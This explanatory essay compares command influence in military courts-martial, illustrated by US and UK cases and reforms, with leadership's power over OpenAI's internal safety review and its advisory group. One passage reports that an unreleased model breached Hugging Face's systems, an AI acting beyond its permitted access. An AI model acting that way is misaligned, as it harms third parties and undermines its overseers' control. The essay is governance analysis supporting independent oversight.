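# Keeping Internal AI Safety Review Independent of Company Leadership: Lessons from Command Influence in Military Courts

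## What command influence is, and how AI companies review their own safety

Command influence is pressure from a military superior on the people who bring, try, defend or review a case in a military court. It can occur without an order or a threat. Members of the armed forces fill most of the roles in a court-martial, which is a criminal trial under military law, and their superiors in the chain of command can give them orders and shape their careers. An officer who votes on a verdict may later need a good performance report from the commander who wanted the trial. In the US, Article 37 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice bans such pressure when it is coercive or unauthorised, and the highest US military court has called it "the mortal enemy of military justice", as Goldberg recounts in *Congressional Influence on Military Justice* (2021).

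At companies that build advanced AI, as in military courts, someone who wants a particular result has power over the people who judge the matter. Before OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, releases a new model, its own staff judge whether the model is safe enough. This is an example of safety review, a company's process for deciding whether it may train a model further, use it internally or release it. Company leadership, meaning the chief executive and the senior executives responsible for products, revenue and research, controls the reviewers' jobs, budgets and deadlines, and usually wants the model released.

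The analogy between courts-martial and AI safety reviews needs to be tested, and parts of it may fail. A court-martial decides what one person did, while a safety review forecasts what a product might do. An engineer can also resign more easily than a soldier can.

### A court-martial, stage by stage

In July 1990, Alexander Findlay, a lance sergeant in the Scots Guards serving in Northern Ireland, drank heavily, pulled a pistol on soldiers from his own unit and threatened to shoot some of them and himself. He fired twice, hitting only a television set. A psychiatrist who examined him two days later blamed a combination of stress and drink, and recommended the minimum appropriate punishment. Findlay pleaded guilty, and a court-martial sentenced him to two years' imprisonment, demotion and dismissal. In *Findlay v. The United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously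 that the court-martial had breached his right to an independent and impartial tribunal. The case is useful here because one officer was involved in almost every stage.

The process begins with the charge. In Findlay's case, the convening officer, whose American counterpart is the convening authority, decided which charges to bring. Goldberg calls the US system "command-centric" because high-ranking officers, rather than professional prosecutors, have traditionally decided whether and when to charge serious crimes. A commander who chooses a grave charge over a minor one has already shown subordinates what he thinks of the accused without giving anyone an instruction.

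The next step is the convening order, which creates the court. Traditional British courts-martial were each created to try a single offence or group of offences, according to an outline of the old air force law on the legal research site Lexploria. Such a court had no permanent members with a term of office to rely on, and the commander who created it also decided when it sat. A major-general who commanded the army's London District issued the order for Findlay's trial on 31 October 1991, according to the statement of facts at lagen.nu, a legal database.

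The same order allows a panel to be chosen, the officers who act roughly as a jury. Findlay's panel had a president and four members, all junior in rank to the major-general. The Independent reported in *MoD braced as judges outlaw courts martial* that they also served in units under his command. The major-general also appointed the prosecuting and defending officers.

Pressure at this point can be very hard to tell from ordinary administration. In *U.S. v. White* (1998), a case before the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, a senior officer had told subordinates to nominate their "best and brightest" as court members. Defence lawyers counted 737 eligible officers at Kadena Air Base, of whom 58 (7.8 percent) were commanders. By the defence's figures, commanders made up 80 percent of court members, and they held seven of the nine seats in White's trial. The trial judge denied the motion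 to dismiss. Either a preference for experienced officers or a preference for officers who think like the convening authority would produce those numbers.

A commander can influence a trial without being in the room, because the members already know who decides their prospects. In one American example, the pressure came from outside the chain of command. While the desertion case against Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl was pending, Senator John McCain said publicly that there would have to be a hearing if Bergdahl received no punishment. McCain gave no order and had no power to give one, but he chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, which has authority over officers' pay, benefits, retirement and promotions. Goldberg reads the remark as giving the officers who would decide the sentence a choice between punishing Bergdahl and being investigated by the people who controlled their careers.

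The last step was confirmation. In Findlay's case, the confirming officer was the same major-general, and he could vary the sentence. Panel members in that position know that he may change a sentence he dislikes, and that he will know which officers imposed it. Parliament had already changed the system in the Armed Forces Act 1996 when the Strasbourg judges ruled.

### A safety review, stage by stage

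OpenAI has also published enough of its procedure for an outsider to follow it. The main document is its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets policy for models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for California and European Union law, refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for how deployment decisions work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the policy in August 2026, so the details may change.

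The review starts with automated evaluations, which staff run on every model the policy covers to look for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If the results are unclear, staff can move to slower "deep dive" work with human experts. A red team, which attacks or stress-tests the model to find dangerous abilities or failures, may work alongside them. According to OpenAI's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before its launch.

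Several months is generous, and the testers did not set it. Leadership can first apply pressure through deadlines and scope. An executive who sets a launch date limits how much the testers can find, even without discussing any findings with them. Outside testing is also discretionary. OpenAI commits to arranging it if the company thinks a deployment warrants it, and when it is "available and feasible".

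Staff then write up the results. A Capabilities Report records what the model can do. A Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could come about, the protections against each, how well those protections work, and the risk that remains. Control over information could influence the review at this point, because reviewers at later stages see mostly what these reports contain. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed extending written review back into training, with structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues.

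The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff. The group determines whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, stronger safeguards or different conditions of release, or ask for more evaluation. It must keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. Leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership may also reappoint members, so a member who wants a second term needs the goodwill of the executives whose launches the group assesses.

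Leadership, which OpenAI defines here as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk. The policy explicitly allows leadership to decide without the group's participation, and the group cannot "filibuster". The chief executive therefore has roughly the same role as the major-general in Findlay's case, at both the start and the end of the process.

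The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees leadership. It can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. These powers are strong on paper, but Caputo (2024) pointed out in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that the directors learn about risks from groups whose membership the chief executive controls. Caputo was writing about an earlier version of the policy, but in the current one leadership still chooses the advisory group and supplies the reports the committee requests.

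Some of the pressure isn't tied to a particular stage, and staffing is the clearest case. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving, to be replaced by an executive in charge of both research and safety (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says the leaders for each subject all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (TNW, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*).

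There is a decent argument for dividing the work that way, because a central team's warnings can be filed and ignored, and specialists who sit beside the engineers may get a quicker response. But those specialists also sit inside the teams that ship the product, which could make them easier to influence, much like the friendly panel a commander would want in a court-martial. The reorganisation alone does not show which effect is larger.

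Leaders can also influence reviewers less openly, through pay and promotion. Caputo worried that members of the safety groups would see standing up to the chief executive as a threat to their jobs and livelihoods, and suggested paying for their work from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth.

Leadership has a lot at stake in safety reviews. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold. An unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that another model, Astra, might have reached the policy's Critical level for cyberattack ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays" to research from the new security standards, and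 puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing power being monitored. OpenAI deserves credit for slowing down, but the episode is weaker evidence about the reviewers' power because, as TNW noted, the company had not said who made the decision.

### Influence and independence

Actual influence distorts a proceeding. In *United States v. Riesbeck*, the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces held that the people who selected a panel had believed that stacking it by gender would influence the result. The court could reach that conclusion partly because, once evidence raises the issue of improper selection, the government must prove a benign motive beyond reasonable doubt, and here it offered no evidence of one.

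Apparent influence is anything that would make an informed outsider seriously doubt that a proceeding was fair, whether or not anyone interfered. For example, in May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, led by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to make recommendations on critical safety decisions (Fortune, 2024). Even if Altman ran the committee scrupulously, an outsider would have wondered how it would tell him to stop. That September, OpenAI announced that Altman was no longer on the committee and that Zico Kolter, a board member and Carnegie Mellon professor, would chair it, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

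Appearances matter in practice because actual influence is hard to prove. The Strasbourg judges found a violation in Findlay's case but awarded him no compensation, because they could not speculate about what a properly constituted court would have done.

Personal independence is also distinct from institutional independence. Jan Leike, who had led one of OpenAI's safety teams, showed personal independence in May 2024 when he resigned and publicly accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". But by leaving, he gave up a position from which he could have acted on the problem. Institutional independence is protected by a body's own rules on appointment, tenure, pay and administration, so it does not depend on the courage of whoever holds the post. The Supreme Court of Canada applied this standard in *R. v. Généreux*, where it held that a General Court Martial was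 not an independent tribunal. It found insecure tenure, inadequate financial security and, in the words of The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Généreux Case*, too little protection for "administrative autonomy". An honest officer on the panel could not have cured these defects, because they lay in the rules.

### Five questions about any reviewer

Courts-martial and safety reviews differ too much for a single measure of independence, but the same five questions apply to both.

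1. **Who appoints the reviewer?** Findlay's major-general picked the panel, and OpenAI's leadership picks the advisory group. In 2024 Caputo described a chief executive who consulted the board on these appointments, and proposed that the board ratify them instead. The current rules on membership mention neither step.

2. **Who can remove, pay or promote the reviewer?** Removal protection is a rule that a reviewer can lose the post only for stated causes, through a process that the reviewed party does not control. Caputo's model is the US Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms with such protection and whose money comes from interest on government securities instead of from Congress. Caputo found no removal protection for OpenAI's advisory group, and the current membership rules contain none.

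3. **Who decides what the reviewer examines, and for how long?** OpenAI's advisory group has one real power here: it makes the final determination when it is unclear whether the policy covers a model. The rules on decision-making guarantee it no minimum time.

4. **Does the finding bind?** On this point the old court-martial was the stronger body. It imposed a sentence, and a confirming officer who disliked the sentence had to change it. OpenAI's advisory group only recommends.

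5. **Who outside the hierarchy can correct interference?** Findlay had a court in Strasbourg that owed nothing to the British Army. Its judges added that later review could not repair the original defect, because he was entitled to an independent tribunal from the start. OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive, but it belongs to the same organisation. In November 2026 the company began work with embedded assessors, members of outside organisations who examine its models or safeguards from inside the company under contract. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. How far they count as outsiders depends on the terms of those contracts.

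## United States: the legal ban on unlawful command influence

The United States dealt with command influence mainly by making it illegal. Commanders kept the power to send cases to trial and choose the panel, but Congress banned them from misusing it, in what is now Article 37 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Congress has more recently given some charging decisions to special prosecutors, but the ban still applies to everyone in the system. Courts have had to decide afterwards whether a superior broke the ban and what remedy the defendant should get.

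### From wartime complaints to Article 37

People complained about command control long before a law banned it. In December 1917 the army hanged 13 Black soldiers in Texas after a mass court-martial, before anyone in Washington had reviewed the verdicts. Samuel Ansell, the army's acting chief lawyer during the First World War, campaigned unsuccessfully for a civilian court of appeal.

The complaints returned with the Second World War. In 1946, a War Department committee concluded that commanders who picked court members had in many instances "made a deliberate attempt to influence their decisions", as Marrazzo recounts in *Apparent Unlawful Command Influence* (2022). Congress enacted the Uniform Code in 1950 partly in response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Appellate Court* (2020). Along with the ban, Congress created a civilian appeals court, today's US Court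 of Appeals for the Armed Forces. The court mattered at least as much as the ban, because it let an accused soldier take a complaint about a general to judges the general did not command.

Congress has since made two main changes. In 1968 it barred superiors from using performance reports to punish court members and defence lawyers, and it exempted general lectures on military justice from the ban on unlawful command influence. In 2019 it rewrote much of the article, and the new text applies to violations committed on or after 20 December of that year.

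### What Article 37 forbids

Article 37, now titled *Command influence* in the U.S. Code, bars convening authorities and other commanding officers from censuring, reprimanding or admonishing a court, its members, the judge or the lawyers over a verdict, a sentence or anything else they do in a case. Since 2019 it has also barred commanders from deterring witnesses. A wider rule bars everyone subject to military law from trying to coerce a court-martial, or trying to influence its verdict or sentence "by any unauthorized means". It also protects the officers who convene cases and review results.

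The rule on performance reports protects panel members more than lawyers. A superior writing a report that bears on promotion, assignment or retention may not consider a person's work as a panel member, even to praise it. Superiors can still assess a lawyer's legal work, but may not lower a rating because of the zeal with which the lawyer represented a client. This limit is harder to enforce, since a superior who dislikes zeal can call it poor judgement. The older text protected only lawyers for the accused. The 2019 text protects lawyers for "any person", which includes lawyers who represent victims, according to *Article 37, Command Influence* (Farrell, 2020), a set of training slides from the army's law school.

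The article also allows a senior officer to discuss in general terms what a junior commander should consider when deciding how to handle an alleged offence, and the junior commander may ask for advice. The senior officer may not direct the outcome of a specific case but may take the decision away from the junior commander, which at least makes clear whose decision it is.

The ban does not cover people outside military law. A member of Congress with no military status cannot commit unlawful command influence, as the Congressional Research Service points out, however much power that member has over officers' careers.

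### The Biagase test

Most claims under Article 37 depend on who has to prove what, which the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces settled in *United States v. Biagase* (1999).

Keith Biagase, a Marine lance corporal, confessed to taking part in one of a series of beatings and robberies. His company commander passed a copy of the confession to the unit's first sergeant, and several leaders condemned the conduct at formations. They left out Biagase's name, but the people he worked with knew who had confessed. Nobody had threatened Calloway, a fellow lance corporal, but he hesitated to speak up for Biagase because he thought it might lose him leave or make his life harder.

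The court's test for a claim made at trial runs as follows:

1. The accused must produce "some evidence" of facts that would amount to unlawful influence if true. Those facts must have a logical connection to the court-martial, in the sense that they could make it unfair. This is a low threshold, but a bare allegation or speculation does not meet it.

2. The burden then moves to the government, which can answer in any of three ways. It can show that the alleged events did not happen, that they do not amount to unlawful influence, or that the influence will not affect the proceedings.

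3. Whichever answer it chooses, the government must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. In Biagase's case the government had argued for a weaker standard, "clear and positive" evidence, on whether the influence had happened at all. The court refused.

On appeal, the accused must initially show more, including that the trial was unfair and that the influence caused the unfairness. The test is still more generous to the accused than the tests for most legal motions. This is justified because the command holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

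Biagase lost anyway, largely because the trial judge had already acted. The judge rebuked the unit's leaders in open court and barred the first sergeant from any role in rating witnesses who testified for Biagase. If any of those witnesses received a lower rating than before, the command had to justify it in writing. The judge also offered to order any reluctant witness to appear. Four noncommissioned officers then gave favourable testimony, and the defence could not name anyone who had refused.

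One appeals judge, Sullivan, agreed with the result but accused his colleagues, with some justification, of a "timid dance with command influence" because they would not say firmly that it had occurred. Still, the trial judge's orders are probably the most useful part of the case, because they protected particular people from a particular superior before the verdict, when doing so could change what the panel heard.

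### Riesbeck: a panel nobody admitted to stacking

John Riesbeck, a Coast Guard petty officer, stood trial for rape while senior leaders were under intense outside pressure over sexual assault. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces found that the people who chose his panel had stacked it by gender, but only after his case had gone through the appeal courts twice.

Four admirals took part in the selection. Three of them used rosters that listed each person's gender. Women made up 20 percent of the eligible officers and 13 percent of the enlisted pool, yet seven of the ten people selected were women. Five of the seven were victim advocates, trained to support victims of sexual assault. After challenges, five women and two men heard the case, and four of the women were advocates.

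No one ordered this. A judge who held a hearing after the trial found no coordination among the admirals. He thought three of them had most likely decided, consciously or not, that it was very important to have many women on the panel. The fourth admiral approved the list without knowing the legal criteria for choosing members. The appeals court held that his ignorance did not cure what the others had done.

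The case shows how much a challenge to panel selection depends on records. The defence in *White*, the Kadena case, had striking percentages, with commanders holding seven of nine seats, but it lost. The court has said that statistics alone are generally not enough. Riesbeck had the rosters, evidence that two of the admirals had departed from their usual practice, and findings that only gender distinguished the women chosen.

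The court dismissed the charges with prejudice, so the government cannot bring them again. It noted that the prosecution's case was weak and that the officer who investigated before trial had recommended dropping the rape charge. It also blamed the trial judge, who had rejected Riesbeck's objection as too late without looking into it, and the Coast Guard's appeals court, which had upheld the conviction twice. The court called this history "a stain on the military justice system". Riesbeck's sentence included three months' confinement, and the final ruling came in January 2018, more than three years after his first appeal failed.

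### Barry: pressure on the convening authority

Commanders can be targets of influence too. In *United States v. Barry* (2018), the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces heard a case in which an admiral regretted approving a conviction.

A military judge convicted Keith Barry, a Navy special warfare operator, of sexual assault and sentenced him to three years' confinement and a dishonourable discharge. Rear Admiral Patrick Lorge, the convening authority, had to decide whether to approve the conviction and sentence. He spent two and a half months reviewing the record and came to think Barry might be innocent. His legal adviser repeatedly told him not to set the conviction aside and reminded him of the political pressure on the system.

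On 30 April 2015 Rear Admiral James Crawford, the Navy's second most senior lawyer, visited Lorge. According to the judge who later investigated, Crawford either told Lorge not to put a target on his own back or gave him the impression that overturning the conviction would do so. Lorge approved the conviction and attached a statement of his doubts.

The evidence of what Crawford had said was thin. Crawford denied making the remark, and Lorge could not remember it but thought he would have taken it as a joke. However, a more junior lawyer, Lieutenant Commander John Dowling, remembered Lorge repeating it to him soon after the meeting. Dowling remembered this because the remark had surprised him.

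The appeals court affirmed Barry's conviction on 27 April 2017, which nearly ended the case. Eight days later, Lorge signed a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that he would not have approved the findings without the pressure he felt from senior civilian and military leaders. The court reopened the case, ordered a hearing before a judge from outside the Navy and Marine Corps, and later dismissed the charge with prejudice. By then the Navy had promoted Crawford to head its legal corps.

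The ruling extended the ban to people with no command authority. The court also held, by three votes to two, that unlawful influence need not be intentional, and it did not question Crawford's motives, as the ABA Journal reported in *Military high court finds that top Navy lawyer engaged in unlawful command influence*. Judge Margaret Ryan argued in dissent that words such as "attempt" and "coerce" imply intent.

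Lorge testified that he had not seen a threat to his own career. He worried that overturning the conviction would bring "hate and discontent on the Navy". No rule about performance reports would have relieved that pressure, because it acted on his loyalty to the Navy.

### Gilmet: a warning to defence counsel

The career threat was much more direct in *United States v. Gilmet* (2023). Eric Gilmet, a Navy chief hospital corpsman, was charged with involuntary manslaughter and other offences. On 18 November 2021, Colonel Christopher Shaw, who oversaw job assignments for Marine Corps lawyers, met defence lawyers at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina. He described a plan to have a senior military lawyer, instead of commanders, decide whether to send certain crimes to trial. Captain Matthew Thomas, one of Gilmet's lawyers, asked what would protect the senior lawyer from outside pressure, and mentioned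 the protections that defence counsel already had.

Shaw replied that those protections were "a legal fiction". He told Thomas that he knew who Thomas was and which cases he was on, "and you are not protected". Marine Corps Times' *Military's top judges dismiss case against last MARSOC 3 defendant* (2023) reports a further comment by Shaw, that superiors on promotion boards would know "what you did".

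By then, Article 37's ban on low ratings for zealous defence work was about half a century old. But the rule covers what superiors write in reports and similar documents, and an officer on a promotion board could hold a lawyer's cases against them without writing anything down.

Thomas and a second military lawyer, Captain Riley, concluded that they could no longer represent Gilmet properly without risking their careers. They consulted their professional rules, their state licensing bodies and a supervising attorney, and still thought they had a conflict of interest. Gilmet reluctantly released them from the case. The trial judge dismissed the case in February 2022. That August the Navy-Marine Corps appeals court reinstated the charges and attributed the lawyers' fears to a "mistaken belief", according to Task & Purpose. A year later the highest military court restored the dismissal.

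The court also explained why the Marine Corps' attempts to repair the damage failed. The Corps had removed Shaw from the assignments process, and a general had sworn that defence work did not harm careers. The government also noted that many senior officers had done such work, and that Thomas himself had just won a prestigious post. The judges thought none of this repaired the relationship between Gilmet and his lawyers. Shaw had described a widespread attitude, and removing one man did not change it. The general's affidavit appeared only after Gilmet's lawyers filed their motion, and there was no sign that anyone had sent it to the people at the meeting. The Corps had chosen Thomas for the post before Shaw spoke.

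The court compared the case with *United States v. Rivers* (1998), in which a battery commander had discouraged soldiers from associating with people involved in drugs. He called the soldiers together again, took back his remarks, apologised and promised that no witness would suffer for testifying. Two of his superiors attended and backed him up, and the unit recorded the meeting for anyone who had missed it. Every potential witness the parties had identified remained willing to testify. Shaw, by contrast, claimed not to know Thomas, although he had texted another officer about him.

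The dismissal was again with prejudice, so remarks by an officer who had no part in the manslaughter case ended it without a verdict. The choice of remedy deserves some caution as a precedent, because the government argued for a lesser one only at the last hearing. The judges said the argument might have merit but declined to consider it so late.

### When only the appearance is wrong

In all three of those cases the court found actual influence. In *United States v. Boyce* (2017) it overturned a conviction without finding any.

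Lieutenant General Craig Franklin, who commanded the Third Air Force, set aside a conviction for sexual assault and declined to send another sexual assault case to trial. Congress and the press criticised him heavily for both decisions. The Secretary of the Air Force then told him to retire or lose his command. Two weeks later, in an unrelated case, Franklin sent Airman Rodney Boyce to trial for rape and assault.

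Air Force Times' *Court overturns rape conviction, citing unlawful influence* quotes the judges as noting that the Secretary could have removed Franklin immediately if she thought he was refusing another strong case. The judges also thought a different general would probably have sent Boyce to trial anyway. They reversed the conviction but allowed a retrial.

The test in *Boyce* begins like the one in *Biagase*. The accused offers some evidence of unlawful influence, and the government can rebut it by proving beyond reasonable doubt that the facts are wrong or do not amount to unlawful influence. If it cannot, it must prove, to the same standard, that the influence did not put "an intolerable strain" on public perception of military justice. The court finds such a strain, and the accused wins, if an objective, disinterested and fully informed observer would have a significant doubt about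 the fairness of the proceeding. The accused does not have to show that the influence harmed him, because the test concerns harm to public confidence.

The hardest case was *United States v. Bergdahl* (2020). Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl walked away from his post in Afghanistan in 2009, spent five years as a prisoner of the Taliban, and pleaded guilty to desertion and misbehaviour before the enemy. He argued that public remarks by Senator John McCain and President Donald Trump had made his prosecution look unfair.

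The court first had to decide whether the ban covered either man. It covered McCain because he was a retired naval officer and therefore still subject to military law. His committee chairmanship made his threat of a hearing more serious but did not bring him under the ban. Trump had called Bergdahl a traitor at campaign rallies and suggested that an earlier generation would have shot him. The ban did not cover Trump as a candidate, but as president he had the power to convene courts-martial. On the day of the guilty plea, he declined to comment and then added, "I think people have heard my comments in the past." The judges treated this as an endorsement of his earlier comments. After the sentencing, Trump called the decision "a complete and total disgrace".

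All of this counted as some evidence, but Bergdahl still lost. The judges thought the choice of court-martial was a close question. The officer who held the preliminary hearing had recommended a lesser type that could not impose a punitive discharge. After McCain's remark, General Robert Abrams chose a general court-martial, which could. The majority thought an informed observer would accept his decision because Abrams had sworn that outside comments did not affect him, and because he had access to information the hearing officer lacked about soldiers injured in the search for Bergdahl. The majority added that a lesser trial would have been devastating to morale. Bergdahl had also turned down an offer to withdraw his guilty plea. He received a dishonourable discharge but no prison term.

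Two judges dissented and would have dismissed the charges. They thought the observer would conclude that the remarks had "corrupted" the trial process beyond repair, whatever the likely result. The Congressional Research Service suggested that the majority had in effect asked whether the remarks harmed Bergdahl. If so, the majority had begun to restore the requirement that *Boyce* had removed.

Bergdahl then asked the military court to reconsider on a ground that had little to do with McCain. The trial judge had been looking for a job at the Justice Department during the case and had used his opinion in it as a writing sample. The court refused but left Bergdahl free to seek relief by another route, and he went to the civilian courts. In July 2023 Reggie Walton, a federal district judge in Washington, vacated the conviction because the military judge had not disclosed his job application.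 The ruling rested on a private conflict of interest that the long argument over public remarks had not addressed, since the military judge had sought work in a department that answered to the same president who had denounced Bergdahl. It was a first-instance ruling, open to appeal.

### The 2019 amendment and the dispute over appearances

By then, Congress had changed the law for later cases. Under the amended Article 37, a court may not overturn a finding or sentence over command influence "unless the violation materially prejudices the substantial rights of the accused". The influence must have done real harm to the accused's legal position. Damage to public confidence is no longer enough, as Farrell taught army lawyers, so an accused in Boyce's position would probably lose today.

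Marrazzo welcomes the change and thinks the courts should abandon the apparent-influence doctrine entirely. Part of his argument is that the doctrine exceeds the court's authority. Article 37 has never mentioned apparent influence. The idea first appeared in a 1954 concurring opinion, and military judges developed it from there. Their court has only the powers Congress gave it, and Article 59 already barred it from reversing a case over a legal error that did not harm the accused.

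He also sees merit in Judge Scott Stucky's objection in *Boyce* that the imaginary observer, who knows everything, including that no actual influence occurred, would have no reason to doubt that the trial was fair.

The objection is clever, but it overstates what an "informed" observer can know. An observer can know everything in the record and still not know how much the Secretary's ultimatum affected Franklin, who may not have known himself. A court that finds no actual influence is judging the evidence, and a reasonable person can accept that judgement and remain uneasy.

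The case for the doctrine is that military courts need the trust of people who cannot see inside the chain of command. The court has said that apparent influence can be as devastating as real manipulation. According to Task & Purpose, the trial judge in Gilmet's case similarly wrote that the episode would "confirm the fears" of people who think the system is stacked. Marrazzo agrees that appearances matter, but he would protect them with carefully reasoned appeal opinions that explain why a trial was fair, and he cites *Bergdahl* as a model. This seems optimistic, since that opinion did not reassure two of the court's five judges.

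However, the court in *Boyce* threw out a rape conviction in a case that it believed would have gone to trial anyway. The burden fell on the complainant, who faced the prospect of a second trial, rather than on the people who had pressured Franklin.

Marrazzo is probably right that, under current law, the accused must show harm. He also argues that only deliberate interference counts, and he reads Congress's 2019 addition of "attempt to" before "influence" as confirming this. That argument would weaken the ban more if courts accepted it, because a great deal of pressure in a hierarchy comes from people who think they are giving friendly advice. A case like *Barry* could then fail, since the majority there did not believe Crawford had acted intentionally. *Riesbeck* might also be in doubt, because the admirals' preference may have been unconscious.

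The courts have moved cautiously. Marrazzo reports that the Air Force's appeals court looked for harm to the accused in *United States v. Batson* (2021) and found none. In *United States v. Gattis* (2022), the Navy-Marine Corps court held that the statute barred it from granting relief for apparent influence. It then applied the *Boyce* test anyway and reached the same result, which suggests it wasn't sure the old test no longer applied. The highest military court avoided the question in *Gilmet* (2023) because it had found actual influence.

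*Gilmet* also shows that the amendment left the core of the ban intact. Shaw made his remarks almost two years after the new text took effect, and Gilmet still won because losing his chosen lawyers counted as material prejudice.

### What a ban enforced after the event achieves

It is hard to say how much pressure Article 37 prevents, because the known cases are only the ones that somebody exposed. Nobody can count the remarks that officers held back because of the rule, or the ones that worked and stayed secret. The rule clearly doesn't prevent everything, since a colonel in charge of lawyers' careers told a room full of lawyers that their legal protection was fictional.

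Enforcement depends first on someone with a reason to complain. A person facing prison has a very strong reason but may not have the facts. Barry could not have known what Crawford said to Lorge in private, and he won because Lorge came forward. Riesbeck's lawyers needed the selection papers. Gilmet was lucky, in a sense, that Shaw spoke in front of witnesses.

The ban also depends on judges outside the military hierarchy. The services' own appeals courts, where serving officers usually sit as judges, upheld Riesbeck's conviction twice and reinstated the charges against Gilmet. The civilian judges above them reversed both decisions. Without those civilian judges, the text of Article 37 would not have protected either man. Bergdahl won relief further outside the hierarchy, in a civilian court, but not because of Article 37. The military courts had rejected his command influence claim, and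 he won because the judge in his court-martial had not disclosed a job application.

Even when enforcement works, it affects the case rather than the person who interfered. The armed forces have an institutional reason to keep officers quiet, since one careless remark can get the charges dismissed in a serious case, but the individual officer has a much weaker reason to stay quiet. Crawford, for example, rose to the top of his profession while Barry's appeal was under way.

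The most serious gap is that the ban works less well against pressure for leniency than against pressure for a harsher result. All of these claims came from people whom the armed forces had prosecuted. If a superior presses a commander to drop a case quietly, there is no convicted person to appeal, and there may never be a trial record to examine. Pressure on an AI safety review would usually be similar, pushing reviewers to clear the model.

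## United States: moving prosecution decisions away from commanders

In December 2021 Congress went beyond the ban in Article 37 and took some prosecution decisions away from commanders. For certain serious crimes, a military lawyer who does not answer to the commander now decides whether a case goes to trial.

### The reform of 2021

The pressure for change came from the armed forces' handling of sexual assault. In January 2021 the president directed the secretary of defence to start an inquiry, and the Independent Review Commission on Sexual Assault followed in February, according to the Department of the Air Force's *About the Office of Special Trial Counsel*. The commission reported that July. *Ensuring Office of the Special Trial Counsel Prosecutorial Independence* (2025), by the Military Justice Review Panel, an expert body that reports to Congress, summarises the commission's findings.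 Service members often thought their immediate commanders ignored bad behaviour or had a conflict of interest. Even those who admired their commanders doubted that the commanders were qualified to decide whom to prosecute and for what.

In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2022, the annual law on military policy, Congress added Article 24a to the Uniform Code and created the Offices of Special Trial Counsel, whose prosecutors are officers and qualified lawyers. The services had two years to prepare, and the offices took up their powers on 28 December 2023. Austin said in *Statement by Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III* that decisions on whether to prosecute 13 serious offences would pass from commanders to four offices. The Army, Navy and Marine Corps have one each, and the Air Force and Space Force share the fourth.

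These "covered offenses" include murder, manslaughter, kidnapping, domestic violence, stalking, child pornography and most sexual offences, according to the U.S. Army. Since 1 January 2025, they have also included sexual harassment when an inquiry has substantiated a formal complaint. Special trial counsel may also choose to take over certain older cases.

### What the prosecutors decide and what commanders keep

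Article 24a, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, reserves several decisions for special trial counsel. Only they may determine whether a reported offence is on the list of covered offences. Once they take a case, only they may send the charges to a general or special court-martial, drop them or agree a plea deal. They may also take over related offences and any others the same suspect is accused of. Their decision to send charges to trial binds the convening authority, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot make binding decisions about a release.

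The lead special trial counsel, a general or admiral, runs each office and reports directly to the civilian secretary of that service. Under the Department of Defense's *Policies Governing Offices of Special Trial Counsel* (2022), the lead counsel serves a renewable fixed term of at least three years. Only the secretary, or the secretary's superior, may remove the lead counsel early, and only for cause. Only the secretary may write the lead counsel's performance report. Prosecutors under the lead counsel also serve for at least three years, and only people inside the office may rate them. The suspect's and victim's commanders can give their views on what should happen, but the prosecutor may ignore those views.

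Commanders still handle every offence that is not on the list. They also choose the panel, even when a special trial counsel brings the case, because Article 25 has the convening authority select the members who are "best qualified" in his or her opinion. An admiral could still stack a panel, as in *Riesbeck*. Congress did limit the panel's power by having a military judge set the sentence in all non-capital cases for offences committed since the offices opened.

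Commanders also get a case back if a special trial counsel declines to prosecute it. They may then handle it in any way except by sending a covered offence to a general or special court-martial. The courts disagree about how much that exception prohibits.

In September 2024, police went to the home of Marine Lance Corporal Thomas Kruse, whose wife said he had strangled her several times that night and thrown her down the stairs. The special trial counsel took the case the next day but returned it in February 2025 because the evidence did not meet the office's standard for bringing charges. A Marine general then sent Kruse to trial for the same conduct on charges of assault and aggravated assault, which, unlike domestic violence, are not covered offences. The trial judge dismissed the assault charges and objected to commanders avoiding the law "through clever charging decisions". In *United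 States v. Kruse*, decided in January 2026, the Navy-Marine Corps appeals court reversed that ruling. It read Article 24a as barring commanders from charging covered offences, but not from charging other offences based on the same conduct.

In 2026, the Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals reached the opposite result in a sexual harassment case. It held that, at least in the circumstances before it, the convening authority could not send the underlying conduct to a court-martial once a special trial counsel had taken the case and declined to prosecute.

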